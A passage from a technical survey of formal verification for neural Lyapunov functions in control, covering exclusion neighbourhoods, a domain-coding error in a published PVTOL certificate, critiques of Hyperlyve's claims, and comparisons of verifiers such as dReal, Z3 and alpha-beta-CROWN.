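If the set W ≤ c₂ also does not touch the domain's boundary, every trajectory that starts in it passes through the band into the ellipsoid, where the quadratic guarantees convergence to the origin. W therefore does not need to be zero at the origin or decrease near it. The same step could complete the band theorem of Li and colleagues if their inner set fits inside a verified ellipsoid.

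Bechihi and Kapnopoulos instead build the local proof into a single composite function,

V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀP_θx,

where φ is a network with one hidden layer of tanh units. Near the origin, φ(x) − φ(0) is approximately mx, where m is the row of partial derivatives of φ at 0. The squared term then contributes xᵀmᵀmx. They solve AᵀP₁ + P₁A = −I and set P_θ = αP₁ − mᵀm, which cancels that contribution. V is therefore close to αxᵀP₁x near the origin and changes at the rate −α‖x‖² plus terms that shrink faster than ‖x‖². Choosing α large enough keeps P_θ positive definite.

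Bounds on the network's weights and on the derivatives of f then give a radius within which V is certain to decrease, and the solver checks only the states outside it. In their experiments, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos have the solver skip a ball of radius 10⁻⁴. They do not report the radius their formula gives for the trained networks, so a reader cannot confirm that the local proof covers the whole ball.

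Both approaches need a differentiable closed loop whose linearisation is stable. This rules out ReLU controllers with a kink at the equilibrium and systems such as dx/dt = −x³. Where the approaches apply, the size of the exclusion is a poor measure of the result's strength. The November 2026 *Hyperlyve* paper contrasts its exclusion of 10⁻⁶ with one of about 10⁻² in LyZNet, a later tool by Liu and colleagues. But LyZNet pairs its network with a quadratic function, and covering the larger gap with a quadratic certificate proves more than leaving a tiny gap open.

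### An exclusion that removed almost half the domain

A programming error can make the excluded set far larger than intended. Wu and colleagues reported a certificate for a planar vertical take-off and landing aircraft (PVTOL), which has six state variables. Their paper defines the domain as all states with 0.1 ≤ ‖x‖∞ ≤ 1, where ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the coordinates. This definition excludes a cube around the origin with one millionth of the volume of the full box.

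Yang and colleagues found that the released code applied the lower limit to the smallest absolute value among a state's coordinates. The program therefore skipped every state with at least one coordinate between −0.1 and 0.1. These states make up 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of the box. They form slabs that run across the box and divide the checked part into 64 pieces. An aircraft that moves from left to right of the target has to pass through an unchecked slab.

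The results in the paper came from this error. Yang and colleagues reproduced them using the wrong domain and the code available on 10 December 2023. Wu and colleagues released corrected code on 29 December, but it could not finish training on the PVTOL with the correct domain, so the published PVTOL certificate has no support. Yang and colleagues' own PVTOL run does not certify the system either, because they deliberately used the same faulty domain to compare the speed of the two verifiers.

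A reviewer can catch this kind of error by drawing random states from the full box and calculating the percentage that the program treats as part of the domain. Here it should have been almost 100%, but it would have been 53%.

### Whether Hyperlyve certifies a whole polytope

The first *Hyperlyve* paper, from May 2026, addressed only whether a ReLU network satisfies the Lyapunov conditions inside a chosen region. The *Hyperlyve* paper of November 2026 describes the method as certifying an entire given polytope (a shape with flat sides, such as a box), whereas two competing methods certify only a region of attraction found inside their domain. According to the paper, this typically gives a much larger certified volume.

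The method tests whether V is zero at the origin, positive at the corners of each linear piece of the network, and decreasing inside each piece. The tests do not check whether trajectories stay in the polytope, and the paper's assumptions do not require them to. The claim therefore holds only where the model keeps trajectories inside it.

One of the benchmarks models an epidemic on a network. Each coordinate is the infected share of one group, and the domain is [0, 1]ᵖ for p groups. A share of 0 cannot fall, and when a share is 1 nobody is left to infect, so recovery lowers it. No trajectory can leave the domain, so a proof that V decreases throughout it covers every starting state except those in the tiny region excluded at the origin. Versions of this model account for eight of the thirteen systems in the main comparison.

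The claim fails for the polynomial system from the first section, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂, on the box [−10, 10]². At (10, 5), dx₁/dt = 40, so the trajectory leaves the box immediately, and x₁ reaches about 109 before decreasing. The logarithmic function in the first section proves that the trajectory converges, but a check that stops at x₁ = 10 cannot prove this. The claim also fails for a two-link robot arm whose angles and speeds all range over [−π/8, π/8], since any positive speed at the largest angle takes the arm out of the box.

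The repair would need little extra computation. V is linear on each piece, so its smallest value on the polytope's boundary occurs at a corner of some piece, and *Hyperlyve* already evaluates V at all of those corners. Trajectories cannot leave the set of states where V is below that value. The volume of this set is the one to compare with the volumes of the regions that competing methods certify.

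## Proving the conditions at every state in the domain

A verifier tries to determine whether a condition, such as the decrease of V between two levels, holds at every state in a bounded domain. It returns a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, neither. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it confirms every true property. An incomplete verifier may waste effort by failing to confirm a valid Lyapunov function, while an unsound one may accept an invalid function, so its certificate does not prove that the conditions hold.

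### SMT solvers and delta-completeness

An SMT solver decides whether a formula over real numbers has a solution, so the analyst gives it the negation of the claim. For a continuous-time system, Chang and colleagues write

(x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε) and (V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ 0),

with x restricted to the domain. Any solution is a counterexample outside a ball of radius √ε. If no solution exists, V is positive and decreasing at every state in the domain outside that ball. For the running example, with V = x², the domain [−0.9, 0.9] and ε = 0.01, the formula reduces to

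0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9 and −2x² + 2x⁴ ≥ 0.

No algorithm can decide every such formula exactly if the formulas can contain sines. The solver dReal therefore works to a tolerance δ > 0 that the user chooses, and returns one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" means that the original formula has no solution, which proves the claim. "Delta-satisfiable" means only that the formula has a solution once its inequalities are loosened by δ. An algorithm that always returns one of these answers correctly is called delta-complete.

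The slowest decrease in this range is 0.0198, at |x| = 0.1. With δ = 0.001, even the loosened formula has no solution, so dReal must return "unsatisfiable". With δ = 0.05, x = 0.1 satisfies the loosened formula, and dReal may return that state as a counterexample although V decreases there. Such a false alarm is harmless in training, where the state is added to the samples. A smaller excluded ball needs a smaller δ. At a radius of 0.01, δ must be below 0.0002 to rule out false alarms.

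dReal accepts polynomials, sines, exponentials and tanh units. It splits the domain into boxes and discards those where interval arithmetic rules out a solution. This works well for short formulas. In the formula for a neural network, each state variable appears many times, and interval arithmetic treats each appearance as if it could vary independently, so the solver needs many small boxes.

### What relaxing a condition does to the claim

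Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions for the ducted fan and the n-link robot. Unlike the choice of δ, this changes the formula that the solver must show to be unsatisfiable. If the solver searches for states where ∇V·f ≥ 0.01 instead of ∇V·f ≥ 0, an "unsatisfiable" result proves only that V never rises at a rate of 0.01 or more. In the running example, V = x² passes this relaxed check on [−1.002, 1.002], even though that interval contains unwanted equilibria at ±1 and states just beyond them that diverge.

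The paper does not state the size or form of the relaxation and refers readers to a project website for its effect. The published results for these two systems therefore do not establish the decrease condition or a certified region. Tightening the threshold, as Liu and colleagues do, would not have caused this problem.

A relaxed check can still support a weaker claim if V has to shrink by a fixed proportion. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give a discrete-time example in which the verifier checks that

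V(next state) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶.

V may rise slightly when it is already tiny. But as long as the trajectory stays in the domain, applying the inequality repeatedly shows that V falls to 10⁻⁵ or lower in the limit. With this tolerance, the inequality does not prove that the trajectory converges to the exact equilibrium, but it still proves that the trajectory enters any sublevel set slightly larger than V ≤ 10⁻⁵.

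### Exact answers for polynomials

Abate and colleagues avoid tolerances by using only polynomials in the network and the dynamics. The solver Z3 is sound and complete for the resulting formulas, so its counterexamples are always real. They send it two queries, one for states where V fails to decrease and one for states where V is not positive. They exclude only the equilibrium, so a proof establishes asymptotic stability.

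The computation needed for verification rises quickly with the degree of V. A second hidden layer of squaring units raises V from a quadratic to a polynomial of degree four. On the two-variable system used in the training section, all five two-layer networks that Abate and colleagues tried succeeded on discs of radius up to 50. One succeeded at radius 100, and none at 200 or 500, within the limits of 100 iterations and 30 seconds for verification.

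FOSSIL, a software tool from the same research group, automates this loop of training and checking. The user supplies the equations and the domain, and chooses the network and the solver. FOSSIL can call Z3 for polynomial problems or dReal for problems with sines and exponentials. The strength of the result depends on the solver. For example, a dReal proof must exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which a Z3 proof can include. Version 2.0, released by Edwards, Peruffo and Abate in 2024, can also train controllers and certify properties other than stability.

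### Mixed-integer programming for ReLU networks

The output of a ReLU unit, y = max(0, z), consists of two straight pieces. If bounds l < 0 < u on its input z are known, four linear inequalities and one variable b that must be 0 or 1 describe the unit exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

Setting b = 1 forces y = z, and setting b = 0 forces y = 0. A whole network can be written as a list of such inequalities. For a discrete-time system, a mixed-integer solver then maximises V(next state) − V(x) over the domain outside the excluded neighbourhood. The solver maintains a proven upper bound on the maximum, and once that bound is negative, the decrease condition is proved.

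The encoding allows only linear relations between variables, so the sines and products in most equations of motion have to be replaced. Dai and colleagues, in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, replaced the dynamics with a fitted network. VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, has a Lyapunov benchmark that also replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a shallow ReLU network, so that ReLU is the only nonlinearity (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

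Extending a proof from the fitted network to the original equations requires a bound on the fitting error. Suppose the network's predicted next state is always within a distance e of the true one, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance. The true next value of V can then exceed the predicted one by at most Le, so it is enough to prove that the predicted V falls by more than Le at every step. This is impossible close to the equilibrium, where the decrease in V approaches zero but e stays fixed.

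Wu and colleagues instead enclosed the dynamics between linear upper and lower bounds on small pieces of the domain. The running example shows how this works. Take steps of length 0.1, so that the next state is 0.9x + 0.1x³, and let V = |x|, which two ReLU units can represent. On [0.4, 0.6], the cube satisfies

0.75x − 0.25 ≤ x³ ≤ 0.76x − 0.24.

The program replaces x³ with a new variable w that may take any value between these lines, including x³ and some values that never occur in the true system. The largest possible change in V is 0.1(0.76x − 0.24 − x), which is at most −0.0336 on this interval. V therefore falls for every allowed w, and so for the true system. If the program had found a violation, the analyst would have had to check it against the original equation, because w might not have equaled x³ there.

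Mixed-integer programming suits small ReLU networks when the system's dynamics are piecewise linear or easy to enclose in piecewise-linear bounds. It is a poor fit for tanh networks because every unit would also need such bounds.

### Sum-of-squares checks of a learned polynomial

If training has already produced a polynomial V, a sum-of-squares program only has to find the squares and multipliers that prove its decrease. In the section on training, counterexamples led to the candidate V = x² − 0.615x⁴ on [−0.9, 0.9]. Its rate of decrease can be written as

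−dV/dt = 2x²[0.23(0.81 − x²) + 1.23(x² − 1/1.23)² + r],

where r = 0.8137 − 1/1.23, or about 0.0007. Inside the interval, 0.81 − x² is never negative, the square is never negative and r is positive. V therefore decreases at every state in the interval except the origin.

Semidefinite solvers use rounded arithmetic, so the squares they return match the target only approximately. Because r is small, a mismatch of 0.001 inside the brackets would invalidate this proof. Converting the coefficients to fractions and checking the identity exactly avoids this problem, as does passing V to another verifier.

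Abate and colleagues took the second course, using Z3 to check functions from the sum-of-squares package SOSTOOLS. Z3 timed out on two of four systems because the coefficients were badly scaled. Among the examples of Chang and colleagues, only the pendulum's sum-of-squares function passed a complete check by dReal, yet they also report that trajectories starting in that function's region left it. These findings contradict each other if the region is a sublevel set inside the checked domain and the simulations used the same controller. Chang and colleagues do not explain the conflict.

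Sum-of-squares checks are a good choice for polynomial systems when V has a low degree, because the result is easy to re-check. They can also handle ReLU units, since y = max(0, z) is equivalent to y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. If the search fails, the conditions may still hold.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound. On a given box, it replaces every nonlinear operation in the condition with linear upper and lower bounds, then combines these into one linear bound on the whole condition. The maximum of this bound is easy to find because a linear function is largest at a corner of the box.

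The method can be followed by hand for V = x² in the running example, where dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴. On [0.1, 0.9], the curve −2x² bends downwards, so it lies below its tangent at the midpoint, −2x + 0.5. The curve 2x⁴ bends upwards, so it lies below the straight line between its endpoints, 1.64x − 0.1638. Adding the two lines gives

dV/dt ≤ 0.3362 − 0.36x.

The right-hand side reaches 0.300 at x = 0.1, so this bound does not prove that V decreases. The verifier splits the interval in half and repeats the calculation on each part.

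| Interval | Linear upper bound on dV/dt | Largest value of the bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 0.9] | 0.336 − 0.360x | 0.300 | Split |
| [0.5, 0.9] | −0.379 + 0.168x | −0.228 | Proved |
| [0.1, 0.5] | 0.149 − 0.888x | 0.060 | Split |
| [0.3, 0.5] | 0.173 − 1.056x | −0.144 | Proved |
| [0.1, 0.3] | 0.0722 − 0.720x | 0.0002 | Split |
| [0.2, 0.3] | 0.102 − 0.870x | −0.072 | Proved |
| [0.1, 0.2] | 0.042 − 0.570x | −0.015 | Proved |

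Four intervals cover [0.1, 0.9], and by symmetry the same proof works for negative x. The intervals are shortest near the equilibrium, where the margin is small.

Drawing the tangent on [0.1, 0.3] at 0.15 instead of 0.2 would have avoided the last split, because it gives the bound 0.0372 − 0.52x, which is at most −0.015 on that interval. The α-CROWN component makes such adjustments automatically by optimising the slopes of the lines. On [0.4, 0.8], the linear method gives an upper bound of −0.19 without a split, while plain interval arithmetic gave 0.50 in the section on training. The linear bound is tighter because it accounts for both terms depending on the same x.

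For a ReLU unit whose input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until only the state variables remain. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

Li and colleagues' tutorial describes the full procedure:

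1. Run a PGD search. If it finds a counterexample, stop.
2. Compute bounds once on the whole domain. If they prove the condition, stop.
3. Split the domain, discard every box on which the bounds prove the condition, and keep splitting the rest. Search the smaller boxes for counterexamples along the way.
4. Return "verified" when no boxes remain, or "unknown" if time runs out first.

The simplest rule splits the longest side of a box. Another rule multiplies each side's length by the size of that variable's coefficient in the linear bound and splits the side with the largest product. The tutorial recommends the second rule in most cases, although it doesn't always help. For a condition made of alternatives, such as "V decreases or V ≥ ρ", the verifier can discard a box once it proves that one alternative holds throughout the box.

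The verifier can also split on a ReLU unit, considering the on and off cases separately. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that this split alone may not improve the bounds, because ordinary bound propagation treats each unit separately and loses the restriction imposed by the split. The β-CROWN component keeps the restriction by adding it to the bound with a multiplier, which it optimises together with the slopes.

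*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes an alternative to linear relaxations for branch and bound. The method expands the condition around a point in the box and bounds the remainder using limits on the condition's second derivatives. In the running example, expanding dV/dt around 0.6 gives an upper bound of −0.10 on [0.4, 0.8], which is enough for a proof but looser than the linear bound of −0.19. The method needs a good limit on the network's second derivatives, so the paper uses networks designed to have one.

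### Why continuous time is harder to bound

The continuous-time condition contains ∇V·f, which multiplies each partial derivative of V by the matching component of f. To compute ∇V, α,β-CROWN adds the steps of the chain rule to the calculation and bounds them like any other operations. Those steps involve more products, because the chain rule multiplies the slopes of successive layers.

Products are difficult to bound with straight lines or planes. If p is at least p_l and q is at least q_l, then

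pq ≥ p_l q + q_l p − p_l q_l.

The two sides differ by exactly (p − p_l)(q − q_l), so the error can be as large as the width of p's range times the width of q's. For p between −1 and 1 and q between −2 and 2, this bound falls to −6, although the product is never below −2. Averaging it with the corresponding bound from the opposite corner gives −2, but this is a constant that does not vary with p and q. Halving both ranges cuts the largest error to a quarter, so splitting helps, but with many products a verifier may need a huge number of boxes.

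A discrete-time condition uses V(f(x)) − V(x), which contains no gradient of V and so avoids these products. This helps explain why Shi and colleagues could verify a six-variable quadrotor in 49 seconds in discrete time, although their certified training also made the networks easier to verify.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, derives linear bounds directly for the derivative of tanh, 1 − tanh², which is a bell-shaped curve. This avoids the errors that add up when a verifier bounds tanh first and then its square. Between about −0.66 and 0.66, the curve bends downwards, so a tangent bounds it from above and a chord from below. Further out it bends upwards, and the tangent and chord swap roles. For an interval that contains both kinds of curvature, the method uses tangents through the endpoints to determine which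 lines are valid bounds. The same construction works for the sigmoid function. Li and colleagues say that the new bounds are much tighter, but their ablation experiments vary only the training, so it is unclear how much the bounds affect verification time.

The new algorithm also saves time when choosing the levels c₁ and c₂ between which V must decrease. Earlier methods used bisection, which repeats the whole verification for every trial level. The new algorithm searches for a counterexample in the box with the worst bound. If it finds one, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude that state and continues. Boxes that it has already verified stay verified, because the narrower band lies inside the previous one.

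### Running times for dReal and α,β-CROWN

Li and colleagues ran both verifiers on their trained continuous-time systems. The table shows one example time per system, in seconds.

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 2 | 39,265 | 3.94 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 | 3.00 |
| Pendulum, stronger motor | 2 | 1,480 | 3.64 |
| Pendulum, weaker motor | 2 | 1,709 | 3.94 |
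| Path tracking, looser limit | 2 | 114 | 3.77 |
| Path tracking, tighter limit | 2 | 142 | 3.67 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | No answer | 76,443 |
| Planar quadrotor, thin band only | 6 | No time reported | 209,504 |

On the Van der Pol oscillator, α,β-CROWN was almost 10,000 times as fast as dReal, taking under four seconds instead of 10.9 hours. The smallest speedup was a factor of 30, slightly below the 40 stated in the paper's summary. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since α,β-CROWN uses a GPU and dReal does not. α,β-CROWN took between three and four seconds on all six two-variable systems, which suggests that fixed start-up time made up much of the total.

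α,β-CROWN took 21 hours to verify the cart-pole and 58 hours to verify the planar quadrotor, even though the quadrotor run covered only a thin band. The faster verifier makes two-variable problems routine and a four-variable problem feasible, but continuous-time verification still requires a lot of computation.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it accepts | What a proof covers | If there is no proof | Where it fits best |
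|---|---|---|---|---|
| dReal | Polynomials, sines, exponentials, tanh | All states outside a small ball | Possible false alarm, or timeout | Small smooth networks with two or three state variables |
| Z3 | Polynomials | All states except the equilibrium | Real counterexample, or timeout | Polynomial systems and low-degree V |
| Mixed-integer programming | ReLU networks and linear relations | The encoded model, outside an exclusion | Counterexample to check against the true dynamics, or timeout | Small ReLU networks in discrete time |
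| Sum of squares | Polynomials | All states in the set, if the identity is exact | Inconclusive | Low-degree V that outsiders must re-check |
| α,β-CROWN | Most network operations, products, sines | All states outside an exclusion | Counterexample, or "unknown" | Larger networks, especially in discrete time |

Trying more than one method is becoming easier because α,β-CROWN now has an interface that copies dReal's. A user can run an existing dReal script in α,β-CROWN after changing the line that imports the solver.

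### Whether the prover can be trusted

A verifier's answer depends on the formula the analyst enters and on the verifier's own code and arithmetic. Verifiers have faults of their own, but the coding error that removed 47% of the aircraft's domain in Wu and colleagues' study was in the formula, so no solver could have corrected it.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on neural-network code. About 3% of their verdicts were wrong, and one tool declared some unsafe networks safe. The results show that a verifier can return a false proof, but the error rate does not carry over to the different tools used for neural Lyapunov functions, such as dReal and α,β-CROWN.

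The rules of VNN-COMP reflect the same concern. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A tool that reports a proof does not have to supply evidence, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no competitor finds the violation. Two of the benchmarks therefore have known answers. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard searches such as PGD. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles, half of which have a solution, into neural networks.

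The proofs reported by the 2026 entrants are not equally reliable. α,β-CROWN came first, and vibecheck, which was built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second. SobolBox can report that a property holds after sampling and optimising the network's outputs, and its developer describes those results as high-confidence but unsound. Agate, which came last, returned invalid counterexamples because of a late bug. False proofs are harder to detect than invalid counterexamples, which can be checked simply by evaluating the network at the given input.

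Numerical tolerances also meant that a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct, because loosening a constraint can create a solution where none existed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports two sets of results because some counterexamples were valid only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required inputs to satisfy the constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output misses its constraint by at most 10⁻⁴ still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

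For Lyapunov functions, a tolerance of this size matters most near the equilibrium. In the running example with V = x², the rate of decrease is below 10⁻⁴ wherever |x| is below about 0.007, so a verifier that ignores violations of up to 10⁻⁴ cannot distinguish a decrease from an increase there.

Rounding errors can also lead a verifier to accept a condition that doesn't hold. In standard double precision, a computer evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ as 0, but gets 1 if it subtracts before adding. A sound verifier therefore has to round its upper bounds up and its lower bounds down. Bound propagation can do this at every step. Mixed-integer solvers are harder to protect, and Szász and colleagues cite a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploited numerical weaknesses in one.

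Numerical precision matters especially for thin bands. The quadrotor's band, from V = 0.2 to V = 0.20001, contains only about 670 single-precision numbers, and computing V with a neural network involves many rounded operations. The description of α,β-CROWN's competition entry lists both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, so a certificate should state which one the run used.

Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would prove a property of the ideal network, whereas a deployed controller computes with rounded numbers. Szász and colleagues designed networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Ordinary trained controllers are not designed this way, but their outputs still differ slightly from those in the proof.

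Several checks reduce the reliance on a single program:

1. **Use a second method.** *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) verifies its examples with both dReal and α,β-CROWN and supplies the code for each. The two programs work differently enough that they are unlikely to share a bug, although both would miss a mistake in the formula.
2. **Plant an error.** The candidate V = x² − 0.62x⁴ violates the decrease condition on [0.1, 0.9] only where x is at least 0.898. A verifier that reports a proof on this interval has a bug or too large a tolerance.
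3. **Require a margin.** Proving that V falls at a rate of at least 0.001 outside the excluded neighbourhood leaves room for numerical errors smaller than that.
4. **Save a proof log.** For branch and bound, this can be a list of the final boxes and the linear bound on each.

A log lets a separate program check the result without repeating the search. In the running example, the log would contain the four intervals marked "Proved" and their lines. The checker would confirm in exact arithmetic that the intervals cover [0.1, 0.9], that each line lies above dV/dt and that each line stays below zero. Researchers have built proof-producing versions of dReal and of the neural-network verifier Marabou for the same purpose. For a large network the log may contain millions of boxes, but checking each one is much simpler than deciding where to split. The checker can be small enough for a person to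 read in full.

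## How proof effort grows with the size of the system

Verifiers that split the domain need boxes small enough for the bounds on each one to show whether the Lyapunov conditions hold there. Halving the width of every box doubles the number of boxes in one dimension, but multiplies it by 64 in six dimensions and by 256 in eight. The number of state variables is therefore the main limit on formal proof, although other features of a system can matter as much in some cases.

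*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* gives a worst-case bound on the number of boxes its branch-and-bound method uses. Suppose the domain is the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, the condition changes by at most K per unit of distance, and the verifier must check it to within a tolerance δ. The bound is then proportional to (2√n·K/δ)ⁿ. With K = 1 and δ = 0.1, this expression is 800 for two variables, 2.6 million for four, 14 billion for six and 100 trillion for eight.

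Actual running times grow more slowly, because good bounds let a verifier discard many large boxes early. Yang and colleagues timed two verifiers on networks trained with Wu and colleagues' code. The mixed-integer verifier took 7.8 seconds for a pendulum (two variables), 448 seconds for a cart-pole (four) and 1,935 seconds for the PVTOL aircraft (six). α,β-CROWN took 11.3, 129 and 217 seconds on the same systems. The aircraft times are too low, because both runs used the faulty domain described earlier.

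Those were discrete-time systems. α,β-CROWN took 21 hours to verify the continuous-time cart-pole in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, almost 600 times as long as the discrete-time one, though the networks differed and the region was far larger.

### What co-NP-completeness means in practice

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A yes-or-no problem is in the class co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a fast algorithm can check. Deciding whether V is a valid Lyapunov function is a natural candidate for this class, because a single counterexample is enough to prove the answer is no. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A fast algorithm for any of them would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

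The November 2026 *Hyperlyve* paper states that both parts of the check are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks: whether V is positive away from the origin, and whether a positive V decreases along trajectories. Both problems are hard, but the paper's proofs have gaps.

For positivity, the proof cites a 1987 result by Murty and Kabadi about quadratic functions, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) provides better support. It shows that checking an upper limit on the output is co-NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in co-NP), even for a network with one hidden layer and one output. Its proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a network g without constant terms is ever positive. A short extra step extends this to Lyapunov functions. For a small enough ε, the function V(x) = ε‖x‖₁ − g(x) is positive away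 from the origin exactly when g is never positive, and the added term needs only two ReLU units per state variable.

For the decrease condition, the proof constructs dynamics whose components add up to an arbitrary quadratic function. It does not check that these dynamics are zero at the origin, as an equilibrium requires. A different construction avoids this problem. On the domain [0, 1]ⁿ, take V = x₁ + … + xₙ and

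dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ(Mx)ᵢ,

where M is a symmetric matrix. The origin is an equilibrium, and dV/dt = −xᵀMx. V therefore decreases exactly when xᵀMx is positive for every nonzero x with no negative coordinates. Testing a matrix for this property, called strict copositivity, is a standard co-NP-complete problem. Since V is just a sum here, all of the difficulty comes from the dynamics.

The proof also assumes that a fast algorithm can check any counterexample, which is reasonable for quadratic dynamics. If f contains sines or tanh units, however, a computer can generally only approximate ∇V·f, so it may be unable to tell a tiny positive value from zero. For such systems the problem is at least as hard as *Hyperlyve* states, and possibly harder.

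Co-NP-completeness concerns the size of the whole problem, not specifically the number of state variables. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) addresses the number of inputs directly and concludes that brute-force enumeration of a ReLU network's linear pieces is "basically best possible" in how its running time depends on the input dimension. Small, sparse weights don't remove this limit, even in networks with one hidden layer.

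These results rule out a method that is fast on every network, but they do not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. A practitioner can draw several conclusions from them:

- Faster hardware adds few dimensions. If each extra variable multiplies the running time by ten, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only three more.
- A counterexample is short, but the log of a proof can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.
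- The design of V matters. The 2025 paper suggests training methods that guarantee efficient verification, or special architectures such as input-convex networks. Convexity makes positivity easy to check, but the decrease condition can still be hard.

### How Hyperlyve divides the problem

The first *Hyperlyve* paper, from May 2026, covered only networks with one hidden layer. The *Hyperlyve* paper of November extends the method to deep networks and adds a training loop. The verifier works as follows:

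1. **Find the pieces made by the first layer.** Each ReLU unit switches on or off along a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Together the hyperplanes cut the domain into polytopes. The program starts in one polytope and crosses its sides into the neighbouring ones until it has visited them all.
2. **Cut each piece with the next layer.** Within a piece, the earlier layers are linear, so the units of the next layer also switch along hyperplanes. The pieces can be cut independently, which lets many processors work at once.
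3. **Check positivity at the vertices.** V is linear on each final piece, so its smallest value there occurs at a vertex. V must be zero at the origin and positive at every other vertex.
4. **Bound the rate of change.** On each piece ∇V is a constant vector, so ∇V·f is a weighted sum of the components of f. Bound propagation gives a linear upper bound on this sum, and a small linear program finds the largest value of that bound on the piece. If it is not negative, the program splits the piece and repeats the step.
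5. **Collect counterexamples.** The program returns one for every piece that fails, and training continues with them.

In the running example, V = |x| is a network with two ReLU units. On [−0.9, 0.9] it has two linear pieces, which meet at 0. V is 0.9 at both ends and 0 at the origin, so it is positive everywhere else. On the right-hand piece ∇V = 1, so dV/dt = −x + x³. The curve x³ lies below the line 0.81x that joins its endpoints, so dV/dt ≤ −0.19x, which is negative for every x > 0. By symmetry, dV/dt is also negative on the left-hand piece.

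The previous section's proof for V = x² needed eight intervals and left out the states with |x| < 0.1. Near the origin, |x| falls at a rate roughly proportional to the distance from the origin, whereas x² falls at a rate proportional to the square of that distance. The larger margin for |x| probably helps *Hyperlyve* shrink its excluded neighbourhood to 10⁻⁶.

A piecewise linear function has no isolated minimum inside a piece, so the origin must be a vertex. *Hyperlyve* ensures this by leaving out the constant terms in the first layer, so all of that layer's hyperplanes pass through the origin. Eight such lines cut the plane into 16 wedges. With 24 units, the first layer can create up to 48 pieces in two dimensions, 4,096 in four and 781,312 in eight.

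Trained networks often have far fewer pieces than the maximum. In *Hyperlyve*'s tests that only listed the pieces, a network with eight inputs had 734, while one with two inputs had 280,217. A larger network with eight inputs had 6.4 million, which the program listed in 16 minutes.

### Why ten variables can be easier than four

The table shows how many seconds each tool took to find and verify a Lyapunov function in *Hyperlyve*'s experiments, with a limit of one hour per run. LyZNet is the tool that Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) built around dReal. Li and colleagues' times include the initial training stage.

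| System | State variables | Pieces in Hyperlyve's V | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 37 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 10,868 | Over 1 hour | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-link arm with neural controller | 4 | 3,010 | Over 1 hour | Over 1 hour | No usable certificate | 3,194 |
| Epidemic, 3 groups | 3 | 85 | 2.6 | 150 | Not run | 7.0 |
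| Epidemic, 7 groups | 7 | 131 | 642 (4 of 5 runs) | Not run | Not run | 13 |
| Epidemic, 10 groups | 10 | 107 | Over 1 hour | Not run | Not run | 77 |

The arm has fewer than half as many variables as the largest epidemic model but took 41 times as long. Most of that time went on training and rejected candidates, but checking the finished function alone also took much longer for the arm, at 143 seconds compared with about 3 for the epidemic model.

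The dynamics explain much of this difference. The arm's equations contain the inverse of a matrix of cosines, products of joint speeds, and a controller with four layers of 64 tanh units. The epidemic equations are quadratic and have no controller. They also have a structure that makes a proof possible by hand. Suppose p groups form a ring, each recovers at rate 1, and each catches the infection from one neighbour at rate 0.5:

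dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + 0.5(1 − xᵢ)xᵢ₋₁.

For V = x₁ + … + x_p, adding the equations gives

dV/dt = −0.5(x₁ + … + x_p) − 0.5(x₁x_p + x₂x₁ + … + x_p x_{p−1}).

This is negative everywhere in [0, 1]ᵖ except at the origin, whether p is 3 or 1,000. A weighted sum also works for other networks of groups, as long as the linearised model is stable. The ten-variable result therefore shows that the tool is fast, but it is not evidence that the tool can handle a ten-variable robot.

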